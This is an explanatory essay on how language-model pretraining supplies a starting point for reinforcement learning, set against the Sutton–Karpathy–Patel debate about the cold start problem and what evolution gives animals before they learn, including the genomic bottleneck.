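# Pretraining on human text as a substitute for evolution in building minds

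## What is pretraining, and why does a learning machine need a starting point?

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network starts as a large collection of random numbers and learns to predict text, mostly written by people. Companies then train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. A network that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

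Evolution gives a foal a body, a nervous system and a set of drives before the foal learns anything. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that pretraining is a "crappy evolution", the substitute that engineers can carry out, and that it produces "ghosts" rather than animals. A month earlier Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had argued to Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that imitating people is the wrong place to start. To follow this dispute, readers need to know how a network learns from text, how it learns from reward, and why learning from reward is so hard without something to begin from.

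### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list that the developers create before training. Common words get a token each, and rare words are split into several. In an example from Columbia University's natural language processing course, *COMS 4705*, "undoubtedly" is a single token despite its length, while "beeaaaach" is split into several. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a list of 50,257 tokens. Newer lists can be longer, such as the list of 128,256 used by the models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026).

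The network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns the tokens so far into a score for every token on the list, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the network's weights, and they hold whatever the network learns in training. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack*, trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch. They drew its 124,439,808 weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 (narrower for some layers). This is called random initialisation, and the method is still in use. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) gives the same 0.02 as the default for the architectures it examines, including the recent Qwen 3.5. A newly initialised network spreads its probability almost evenly over the whole list,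 so "the" is about as likely as any fragment of a chemical name.

Training consists of showing the network a passage and checking, at every position, how much probability it gave the actual next token. The penalty, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for all the". After "So long and thanks for", their example network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, so the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. After "all", it gives "the" a probability of 0.77, for a loss of 0.26. Suppose the next word is "fish", as in the Douglas Adams title, and the network gives it a probability of only 0.05. The loss for that word is 3.00, and the average over the three words is 1.36. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches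 zero.

Multiplying the probabilities of the three tokens, 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.05, gives 0.017. This is the chance that the network would write exactly "all the fish" if it continued the phrase by drawing tokens at random from its own probabilities. The three losses add up to 4.08, which is minus the natural logarithm of 0.017. So a lower loss on a text means the network is more likely to produce that text when given its opening words.

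For each weight, the training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change would reduce the average loss. It nudges every weight in that direction, then moves on to the next batch of text. This procedure is called gradient descent. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token is already in the text. At each position the network receives the true text up to that point, never its own earlier guesses. This is supervised learning in the usual sense, because every input has a correct output. It is also natural to see it as imitation learning, in which the learner copies a demonstrator, because a person wrote the correct output.

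A network that spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. On text kept out of training, Tran and Dang's network had a loss of 6.11 after 250 steps, or about 131 million tokens, and 3.26 at the end, after 9.91 billion tokens. A loss of 3.26 is equivalent to choosing among 26 equally likely tokens instead of 50,257. The network reached it on a tiny amount of text by industrial standards (Patel mentions 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3).

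Much of that drop must come from learning spelling, grammar and the relative frequency of words. But some tokens are hard to predict without knowing something about the world. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". Predicting the next word well takes some arithmetic in the first case and knowing that Virginia Woolf wrote the book in the second. They also give "The professor said that", which a network will tend to continue with "he" if it has seen enough text that mostly refers to professors as men. Pretraining picks up any patterns in human writing that help with prediction, including ones that nobody wanted.

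### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner isn't told which action is best and has to find out by trying. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes a learner that takes actions and receives a number, the reward, from its surroundings. The learner's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and learning means changing the policy to increase total reward. The reward may arrive long after the action that led to it.

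A language model already fits this scheme. The situation is the question plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network, with the same weights and probabilities as before. The reward is often simply 1 if a checking program accepts the finished answer and 0 if it does not. One common method samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and then makes the above-average answers more probable and the below-average ones less probable. If every answer scores zero, all of these differences are zero and the weights don't change.

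Pretraining can teach a network to predict tokens it would almost never have produced itself, because the training text supplies them. When the network gives the true next token a probability of one in 50,000, the loss is large and the correction is strong. Under RL, the network learns only from answers it produces, so a correct answer that it almost never produces teaches it almost nothing.

### The cold start

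If a question has one acceptable answer, ten tokens long, and a network picks each token uniformly from a list of 50,000, the chance of the right answer is (1/50,000)¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. A machine that drew a billion answers a second for the age of the universe would have less than one chance in 10²⁰ of producing the right answer even once. If the network instead gives each correct token a probability of one half, the chance is (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and an ordinary computer will find the answer quickly.

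| Probability of each correct token | Chance of a ten-token answer | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1/128,256 (uniform, longer list) | 8 × 10⁻⁵² | 10⁵¹ |
| 1/50,000 (uniform) | 10⁻⁴⁷ | 10⁴⁷ |
| 1/26 (the small GPT-2's average on web text) | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 3 |

This is the cold start problem. A learner that acts at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. The calculation is a worst case. Most questions have many acceptable answers, though even 10²⁰ of them would raise the chance only to 10⁻²⁷. Some tasks also give rewards more often. In a two-player game, for example, one side wins even if both play at random. Not just any pretraining is enough, either. The small GPT-2 in the table improves the odds by more than thirty orders of magnitude, but they are still hopelessly low for an answer no more predictable than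 average web text.

Karpathy ran into this problem at OpenAI, where he worked on Universe, a project to train agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, years before language models were good enough to build on. He told Patel that an agent pressing keys at random gets too little reward to learn anything, however much computation it uses, and that today's computer-using agents work because they are built on a language model. The same problem occurs in video generation. *Wan-R1* (2026), a paper on training a video generator to solve mazes, reports poor results from applying RL directly to the base model, which almost never produced a correct path and needed supervised training on the task first.

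Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, isolated the effect. They gave a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a map of paths radiating from a central point and asked for the route to a given endpoint. With three paths of three points each, the model was right about 20% of the time before any RL, and all four RL methods they tried learned to solve the task. With ten paths of ten points, it was never right, and all four methods stayed at zero, including three designed for rare rewards. They then kept the algorithm the same and mixed in puzzles with five paths of five points. The model learned those, and the skill carried over to the large ones. Easier puzzles, with only two paths or only two points per path, did not help, because the model could solve them by shortcuts that fail on the large map.

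The experiment tested one small model on one artificial task, but two conclusions follow from it. Pretrained models still face a cold start, but on harder problems. A learner can also get past it without human demonstrations by training on a well-chosen sequence of easier tasks, at least if it can already do the easiest ones.

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) define a base model's coverage as the largest ratio, over all answers, of the probability that the best policy gives an answer to the probability that the base model gives it. This is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model before a good one appears by chance. In the example above, it is about 10⁴⁷ for the uniform network and about 1,000 for the network that is half right on each token. For a simplified class of models, they prove that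 no algorithm that works by sampling can have a running time much below this number, unless training penalizes departures from the base model so heavily that even the best policy has to stay close to it. Clever exploration can reduce the number of rewards the learner needs to see, but it cannot bring the computing time much below this limit.

Here, "cold start" always means the problem, though many recent papers, such as *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), use it for the remedy, a round of supervised training before RL.

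The rows of the table differ in the learner's prior. The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probabilities one assigns before seeing the evidence. Here it means whatever a learner brings to a task before it gets any evidence from that task. Even the random network has a prior, though a useless one. A prior can also do harm. If people hardly ever write the token that a problem calls for, a pretrained network might give it a probability of one in ten million, which is 200 times lower than the chance of picking it at random from 50,000 tokens.

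Sutton and Barto note that what an agent knows at the start, whether from related tasks or from design or evolution, affects what it can easily learn. Both sides therefore agree that a good prior is valuable, but Sutton told Patel that imitating text does not provide one.

### The bitter lesson

His reasons come partly from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay that people on both sides of the argument now cite. Sutton argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have ended up the most effective, "and by a large margin". He attributes this to the steady exponential fall in the price of computation. Researchers who treat the available computing power as fixed try to do better by building in knowledge of the problem. Within a few years far more computing power is available, and methods that can use it outperform theirs.

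Sutton gives four examples. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on built-in knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed notions such as edges and "generalized cylinders". Sutton concludes from these cases that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning. He is generalizing from history and offers no proof that the next case must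 follow the same pattern.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is more careful about human knowledge than its reputation suggests. He grants that building in such knowledge always helps in the short term. Using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to", because working on one leaves less time for the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He criticizes researchers who program in their own picture of how thinking works. The essay doesn't mention language models or pretraining, but it briefly approves of using data from people. It credits "huge training sets" for part of the success in speech recognition, and those were recordings of people talking. Sutton also doesn't ask for systems without built-in assumptions, since the vision networks he praises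 use convolution, which assumes something about how images are structured.

His last paragraph is harder to reconcile with pretraining. There he wants developers to build in only the methods for finding and capturing the world's complexity, producing agents that can discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered". A base model contains a great deal of what people have discovered, but it learned this through a general method that can use large amounts of computation, which is what he recommends in the rest of the essay.

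Neither the arithmetic of the cold start nor the essay settles where a learner's starting point should come from. A policy with a 50% chance of getting each token right is an equally good starting point for reinforcement learning whether it came from a genome, human text or long training on easier problems. The source may matter a good deal later, when the learner has to go beyond what that source contained.

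## What did Sutton object to, and what did Karpathy answer?

In September 2025 Patel asked Sutton whether imitating people might supply that starting point. Patel suggested that a model that has learned from text gets some answers right, and that training on experience can build on those. Sutton said no and gave several reasons, some better than others, during a sometimes testy conversation of about an hour.

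### Sutton's case

One of Sutton's arguments, which he made to Patel, is that a world model lets you predict what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. People have models of the world, and the network only mimics people. He also considers the next token an action, since it is what the chatbot chooses to say and not the world's response to anything. If the user then replies unexpectedly, the network's weights don't change. Sutton concludes that the network made no real prediction, because a system that predicts something should change when it turns out to be wrong.

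Part of this is too strong. A base model trained on transcripts of conversations learns to predict both speakers, so it does give probabilities to the reply. Text also contains many records of what happened. A lab report describes a procedure and then its result, and a network that predicts the result well has indirectly predicted what happened. Predicting what careful writers say about the world is nearly the same as predicting the world.

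Learning from human text can fail where writers are wrong or silent, or where records mislead about causes. For example, houses with fire engines parked outside have more fire damage than other houses. A learner that had only seen lists of such houses might conclude that fire engines cause damage, and sending a few engines to houses at random would correct that mistake. People have often explained this case in writing, but Sutton's objection still holds for cases that nobody has investigated.

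His next argument answers Patel's proposal directly. It goes roughly like this:

1. Prior knowledge is a first guess at some truth, which later evidence can correct.
2. For actions, only a goal makes one choice right and another wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward.
3. A language model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say.
4. Therefore what it learns from text isn't prior knowledge about how to act.

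Patel replied that the model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton disagreed because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. He follows the AI pioneer John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and a goal in this sense has to concern something outside the predictor. Patel then pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton allowed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considers mathematics a special case because working out the consequences of assumptions is like planning with known rules, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

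Sutton also argued from history. He granted that one can always start with human knowledge and then switch to methods that scale, and that this never has to be bad, but he said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He suspects that people become too committed to the human-knowledge approach, though he called this speculation. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

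Patel understandably didn't think this was the crux. People who favour language models also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, but they think a language model is the thing to start from. Sutton's explanation is also about researchers. It is a reason to worry about how laboratories spend their time, but not a reason to expect that a network which has learned from the internet will then learn worse from experience. Later in the same interview, he described the bitter lesson as an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70. That is sensible, but it makes "always" less convincing.

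Sutton instead wants an agent that learns throughout its life from a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Besides a policy for choosing actions, it has a value function, which estimates how well things are going in the long run. In chess, capturing a piece raises the estimate, and the rise reinforces the move long before the game ends. A perception component keeps track of the agent's current situation. A transition model predicts what will follow from each action and learns from everything the agent senses, so the agent has much more to learn from than the occasional reward.

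### Karpathy's reply

Karpathy (2025) begins *Animals vs Ghosts*, posted on his blog on 1 October, by conceding that Sutton has reason to doubt whether language models are "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that they automatically get better with more computation. Researchers at the leading laboratories routinely apply this test to ideas, and they assume that language models pass. But people wrote the pretraining text and curate the examples for later supervised training, and engineers tune the mix of tasks for reinforcement learning. Nobody has a clean "turn the crank" algorithm that could be released into the world and learn from experience alone.

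Karpathy considers two common examples meant to show that such an algorithm can exist. One is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go without human games, but he thinks Go is far too simple and closed to tell us much about the real world. The other is animals, which Sutton relies on heavily. Sutton had told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

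Karpathy answers Sutton's squirrel example with a baby zebra, which can run around the savannah and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. If the zebra's brain started with random weights, its muscles would twitch at random instead of running, so the brain must start with something much better. Karpathy attributes this to DNA shaped by the "outer loop" of evolution, the slow process that shaped the learner before it started learning. He thinks that much of what people call learning in young animals is maturation, and that the rest resembles fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a network that is already capable.

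The zebra example weakens Sutton's evidence more than his proposal. If animals don't start from scratch, they aren't evidence that starting from scratch works. But the example gives no reason to think that text is a good replacement for whatever DNA supplies. Sutton's agent would also do better than the twitching zebra, because it learns from everything it senses and not only from reward. I doubt that this would help it quickly, because a transition model built from random twitches covers only what those twitches cause.

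Karpathy argues that an artificial network also has billions of weights, and that setting them takes a rich signal. Engineers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they do have a vast number of internet documents. Pretraining on a document of 10,000 tokens gives a network 10,000 corrections, while an attempt of the same length at a maths problem, under reinforcement learning, is typically just marked right or wrong at the end. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" and presents it as "one candidate solution to the cold start problem", with reinforcement learning to follow. He agrees with Sutton that animals don't learn this way.

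Karpathy describes the resulting ghosts as a "statistical distillation of humanity's documents" with some further training on top. He grants that they fall short of the bitter lesson, which he treats as an ideal to pursue and perhaps never reach. Still, he considers them "practically" bitter-lesson-pilled, at least compared with much of what came before. He sees two possible futures for them. Further training might make them steadily more like animals, so that the two kinds of mind differ mainly in where they start. Or they might stay permanently different from animals, as planes are from birds, and still change the world.

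Karpathy's main opinions are that animals are still worth learning from and that the bitter lesson is an ideal more than a practical target, and he holds both with "double digit percent uncertainty". He also thinks that the field probably still doesn't take the bitter lesson seriously enough, and that there is a very good chance more powerful ideas exist.

The word "practically" matters because Karpathy is defending pretraining as the best start anyone can currently manage, while Sutton is predicting what will win in the end. Both could be right on this point, since a method can be the best available now and still lose later.

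In *Andrej Karpathy*, the interview published later that month, Patel raised a harder problem for the analogy. The genome is too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to give an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a network the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that a network picks up knowledge in pretraining but also develops general machinery for solving problems. This includes in-context learning, the ability to adapt to examples in the input while the weights stay fixed. He would like to keep the machinery and remove much of the knowledge, which he thinks is probably holding the networks back. This brings him closer to Sutton than the essay does, though he still wants to start from human text.

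### Patel's reply

Patel (2025) gave his own second thoughts in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, a few days after Karpathy's essay. He first restated Sutton's case, in some ways more forcefully than Sutton had. In this restatement, most of the computation a language model uses goes to running it after release, when it learns nothing. Even the reinforcement learning happens in what Patel calls human-furnished playgrounds, where people have chosen the skills in advance.

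Patel objects that Sutton's categories are less separate than they look. He argues that imitation learning is just reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode is one token long and the reward depends on how well the network predicted that token.

The algebra partly supports him. If a network assigns probability *p* to the true next token, samples one token from its predictions, and receives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is *p*. Reinforcement learning therefore changes the weights in the direction that raises *p*, while supervised learning changes them in the direction that raises ln *p*. For a single token the direction is the same, but the slope of ln *p* is the slope of *p* divided by *p*, so the supervised correction is 1/*p* times as large. That factor is 2 when *p* is one half and 50,000 when *p* is 1/50,000, as it is for a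 random network.

The two methods also produce different behaviour once training is complete. If people continue a phrase with one word 70% of the time and another word 30% of the time, supervised learning does best by copying those proportions, while a learner with the all-or-nothing reward does best by always choosing the more common word. Imitation therefore keeps rarer continuations available, and a later reward may favour one of them. So Patel is right that the methods are related, but they differ most at the start of training, which is where he needs imitation to help. Under both methods, the text continues as originally written regardless of what the network guessed, so the network never sees the consequences of its own choice, which was much of Sutton's complaint.

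Patel has a better argument that doesn't depend on the two methods being alike. He asks whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards. Reinforcement learning on top of base models produced the Olympiad results and models that could write working applications, and nobody knew how to achieve this with reinforcement learning from scratch. It then matters little whether one calls the base model a world model or a model of humans. Patel compares the objection to telling someone who is pasteurizing milk to stop boiling it because they will eventually serve it cold.

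He also borrows a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who likened pretraining data to fossil fuel. The supply is finite, but civilization could not have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels, and using coal and oil first didn't prevent it from developing solar power later. The comparison is a good reply to the view that relying on a temporary resource must be a mistake, but a weaker reply to Sutton's worry about commitment, because the fossil fuel industry has also found it hard to move on.

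Patel ends up closer to Sutton's view than he seemed in the interview. He expects language models to reach artificial general intelligence first, but thinks the systems they then build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

### Is there a ground truth in text?

Sutton told Patel that you have ground truth when you can predict what will happen and then see what happens. The next token of a document meets this test, since it is a fact about the document and the network's loss measures how far off the prediction was. Pretraining lacks a ground truth about which *action* is good, but a reward can supply that later.

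A learner can form a prior without having the goal in mind. Someone who has read chess books for years but never played already has useful beliefs about good moves when they first try to win a game. Sutton told Patel that people can provide prior knowledge in reinforcement learning, because the reward makes it possible to check that knowledge. Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning fits that description. Prakash and Buvanesh's small model could already solve some of the easier maps before it had received any reward. Sutton's reasoning therefore doesn't show that text can't provide a prior.

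The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, he calls this sort of reasoning essentialism, because it insists that language models can never do one thing since they lack another, even when people point to models doing it. That criticism fits some of Sutton's remarks but leaves out a real difficulty, which one reader raised in a comment on the essay. The reader proposed replacing everything in the training data about the origin of life with plausible but wrong theories, and predicted that the model would repeat them.

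Suppose that 90% of the documents that answer a question give the wrong answer and 10% give the right one. A network that matches those proportions has an average loss of 0.33 on the answer. A network that gives the right answer 99% of the time, and the wrong one otherwise, has an average loss of 4.15. Because pretraining reduces this loss, it strongly favours the common wrong answer, and more text with the same proportions won't help.

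Such a network may still be a good starting point. If it gives the right answer one time in ten, 16 attempts will include at least one right answer 81% of the time, and a program that recognizes right answers can reinforce them. Without such a program, the network will keep making the mistake. Sutton's objection therefore still applies in part, because a prior from text becomes knowledge about how to act only if something can test it and the network already gives the right action a reasonable probability. Developers can often write such a test for mathematics and programming, but it is much harder to write one for whether advice was wise.

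Sutton has since restated his criticism in a way that fits this better. In a June 2026 speech, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as a cycle of variation, evaluation and selective retention. He said ordinary generative models produce variations but don't evaluate them, so a good new idea "flickers away and is lost". But his examples of AI capable of true discovery include AlphaProof, which works on mathematical proofs, and Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on a language model first pretrained on human text. Sutton evidently accepts that pretraining on human text doesn't rule out discovery, as long as something checks the results.

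Some evidence suggests that models have trouble checking their own answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave models from two leading families 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and sampled eight answers to each. The eight included a correct answer far more often than the model could pick it out using its own judgement, and the gap was wider for more capable models. This supports Sutton's emphasis on evaluation for systems that have to grade themselves, but it doesn't count against pretraining where an outside check is available.

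### Sutton and Javed in 2026

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI startup, to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, as The Next Web reported in *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview about the new company, their objection to pretraining looks much weaker than Sutton's did in his conversation with Patel. Sutton said there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed, his former student, was more direct: "We can do as much pre-training as we want. That's okay." They object to the weights no longer changing once people start using the model.

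Javed doesn't deny that a model can adapt to what is in its input, but he thinks this isn't enough. He gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where one's limbs are. At first they can't walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, which means revising something that had been true all their lives. He wants AI systems to be able to revise themselves that deeply. He acknowledges that some products already update their weights from use, such as the autocomplete model in the programming tool Cursor. But as he understands it, Cursor pools data from many users for each update, so a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else.

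The obvious remedy is to update the weights after every new example, but this tends to destroy what the network already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says it is "totally curable" and proposes two changes. Each weight would get its own step size, which controls how far it moves in response to an example, and the network would learn the step sizes as it goes. Most would be tiny, to protect old knowledge. The training program would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety that random initialization provides. This is still a research plan, and Sutton hopes to combine the two changes well over the next couple of years.

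Even if these algorithms work, Javed doesn't think one can use them to update an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn while it is acquiring its knowledge. He would train a new foundation model from scratch. This puts him in serious disagreement with Patel, who thinks developers might add continual learning to existing language models, for example by letting a model start its own fine-tuning through a tool call. Their disagreement is about the training algorithm, though, and Javed's approach leaves room for human text. He says that part of an agent's experience would be exposure to human culture, and that it should learn from that.

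It's hard to tell how far Sutton himself has moved. He had already told Patel that starting from human knowledge was harmless in principle, and it was Javed who said that pretraining is okay. Sutton now describes language models as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they made it possible to use an enormous amount of computation but are eventually held back by the finite stock of human text. But *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that in a talk in Shanghai on 19 July, the same week he announced Oak Lab, Sutton argued that true superintelligence must break completely with human preconceptions, and that developers should let the agent discover for itself what people have already found.

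These statements would be consistent if Sutton accepts human knowledge that an agent encounters and can test, but rejects knowledge that developers fix in place. On that reading, he and Karpathy agree that a learner may start with what people know. They still disagree about whether copying text is a good way to acquire that knowledge, and about how much of today's training must be dropped before a system can keep learning.

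Sutton also told Sequoia's interviewers that developers will eventually copy an existing agent and let it keep learning, instead of spending fortunes on retraining from the internet. Unlike a child, who has to learn about the world from the beginning, the copy would start with what the original had learned. Copying would make human text unnecessary for every agent after the first, but the first would still need a way past the cold start.

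## What does evolution give an animal before it learns anything?

Genes help animals get past the cold start. Karpathy's newborn zebra shows that this help can be large, but not what it consists of. A genome could supply behaviour that an animal performs without practice. It could also supply brain structure that makes some things easy to learn, rules for how experience changes the brain, or drives that make the animal seek some things and avoid others. Engineers trying to substitute for evolution would need to know which of these to replace.

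### Finished behaviour and maturation

The deer mouse digs a short, simple burrow. Its close relative the oldfield mouse digs a long one with a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops just below the surface, according to *Behavioral genetics and genomics*. *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* reports that mice whose families have lived in laboratories for several generations still dig the burrow of their species. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) cites experiments in which pups reared by foster mothers of the other species dug like their biological parents. Only a few places in the genome probably account for the complex burrow, and different ones affect how long the entrance tunnel is and whether there is an escape tunnel.

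Walking is partly in place at birth. *Early Development of Locomotion in the Term Piglet Model* compares the gait of 25 piglets over their first 96 hours. The relative timing of their legs was the same from the start. Their strides grew longer and they got faster, but most of that change happened within about a day.

A piglet that walks soon after birth has had almost no time to learn, but it has had months to grow. Biologists distinguish learning, which is change due to experience, from maturation, which is growth on a timetable that depends mainly on genes. Across mammals, the timing of the first steps is tied to the maturation of the brain rather than to birth. Researchers can estimate that maturation from the brain's adult size. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that sheep and elk can run so soon after birth because their mothers carry them for longer.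 Their walking circuits don't mature ahead of the rest of the brain. A newborn lamb is therefore further along in its development than a newborn rat.

Rat pups don't walk on their own until they are about two weeks old, but *Gait Transitions in Human Infants* describes newborn rats making coordinated stepping movements when supported, and even after their spinal cords have been cut. So at least some of what looks like a rat learning to walk is its body growing strong enough to use circuits it already has. This supports Karpathy's view that much early "learning" is maturation, at least for walking.

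### Structure, learning rules and drives

Other innate abilities are less complete. Rats have neurons called place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot, and together they form a map. Zador points out that this map appears the first time a pup explores outside the nest. The tendency to make maps is innate, but what a map contains depends on where the rat goes. Similarly, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see one, but they still have to learn who is who.

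Imprinting is an innate learning rule. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) recounts that geese from Konrad Lorenz's incubator followed the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of hatching, which in one famous case was Lorenz's boots. Genes fixed the time window and the kind of thing to learn about, and experience determined which object the geese followed.

Innate preferences make a gosling less likely to imprint on the wrong thing, such as a pair of boots. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched chicks in darkness and showed them animations made of a few points of light. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved as if attached to a walking animal, even when the animal was a cat, so they didn't start with a picture of their mother. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports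 that chicks with no visual experience also prefer face-like patterns and shapes that appear to move by themselves. These crude preferences bring chicks close to the things they most need to learn about.

Ilya Sutskever gives drives a larger role. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that evolution may have built emotions into people as part of their value function. He recalled a man who no longer felt emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk and solve puzzles but took hours to choose his socks. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a critical commentary, reasonably asks whether the damage affected only the man's emotions. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that animals inherit some of their likes and dislikes. Rats, for example, avoid the smell of fox urine without having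 to learn that foxes are dangerous.

### How much innate structure does fast learning need?

Experiments on chicks suggest that very fast learning may not mean an animal already knew most of what it learned. Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone for a week with a single virtual object on a screen, which rotated through only 60 degrees. In the second week, he showed each chick its object from 11 new ranges of viewpoints, next to an unfamiliar object. The chicks recognized their own object. They did so even when its new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen than the unfamiliar object did.

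This looks like innate knowledge of how solid objects change as they turn. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested whether networks without such knowledge could learn the same skill. They rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video game engine and recorded 10,000 images in each from the viewpoint of a simulated agent moving around. They trained networks on those images from random weights, using five methods that required no labels. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. The classifier was right between 68.5% and 82.6% of the time on views it had never seen, depending on the training method, compared with 50% for guessing.

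Those networks were convolutional, so their wiring already assumes some things about images, such as that nearby pixels belong together. The researchers measured how much this helps by testing networks before training. A 10-layer network scored 60.1% and a 34-layer network 76.1%. The best training method then raised the 10-layer network to 88.9% but added only 4.2 points to the 34-layer network. Structure and learning could thus partly replace each other.

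Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, used transformers, the kind of network behind language models, which have no such wiring for space. These networks grouped objects by colour before training, but grouped new objects by shape after training on 80,000 simulated chick's-eye images of one rotating object. The shift to shape didn't happen when the researchers restricted where the agent could look or move.

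These results show that a learner doesn't need innate knowledge of objects, but chicks may still have it. The researchers also had to choose the networks' training method, and they used a classifier trained on labels for the final step. A live chick gets no labels and has to care about the object. Chicks may also need less visual input. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that three images of an object, 15 degrees apart, were enough, though a chick walking around sees each image from many positions.

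### The genomic bottleneck

A genome's size limits how much it can specify. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 36.5 bits, so listing the target of every synapse would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 460 terabytes. That is about 590,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list leaves out the strength of each connection. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and estimates it at "at least six orders of magnitude", which is slightly more than his own figures support.

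The exact ratio depends on what one counts. *Lost in translation* calculates that specifying the brain's synapses would take more than 16,000 times as much information as the genome contains, even with an implausibly low estimate of one bit per synapse and the implausibly generous assumption that the entire genome is about the brain.

Very small brains don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has 302², or about 91,000, entries. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, more than enough to specify that table. The worm's wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next.

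In larger animals, the genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it has to contain rules for wiring them. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" will wire a grid of any size. Since a short rule can produce a large and useful structure, an animal may still be born knowing a lot. But evolution can't pass on an arbitrary pattern of 10¹⁴ connections that a parent learned, however useful it was.

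A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt. Zador argues that this leaves too little time for even a very clever learning algorithm, and that natural selection favors such innate abilities. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both end up equally good, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Selection favors learning when it leads to a higher final level of performance, or when the world changes too fast for genes to adapt. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit is.

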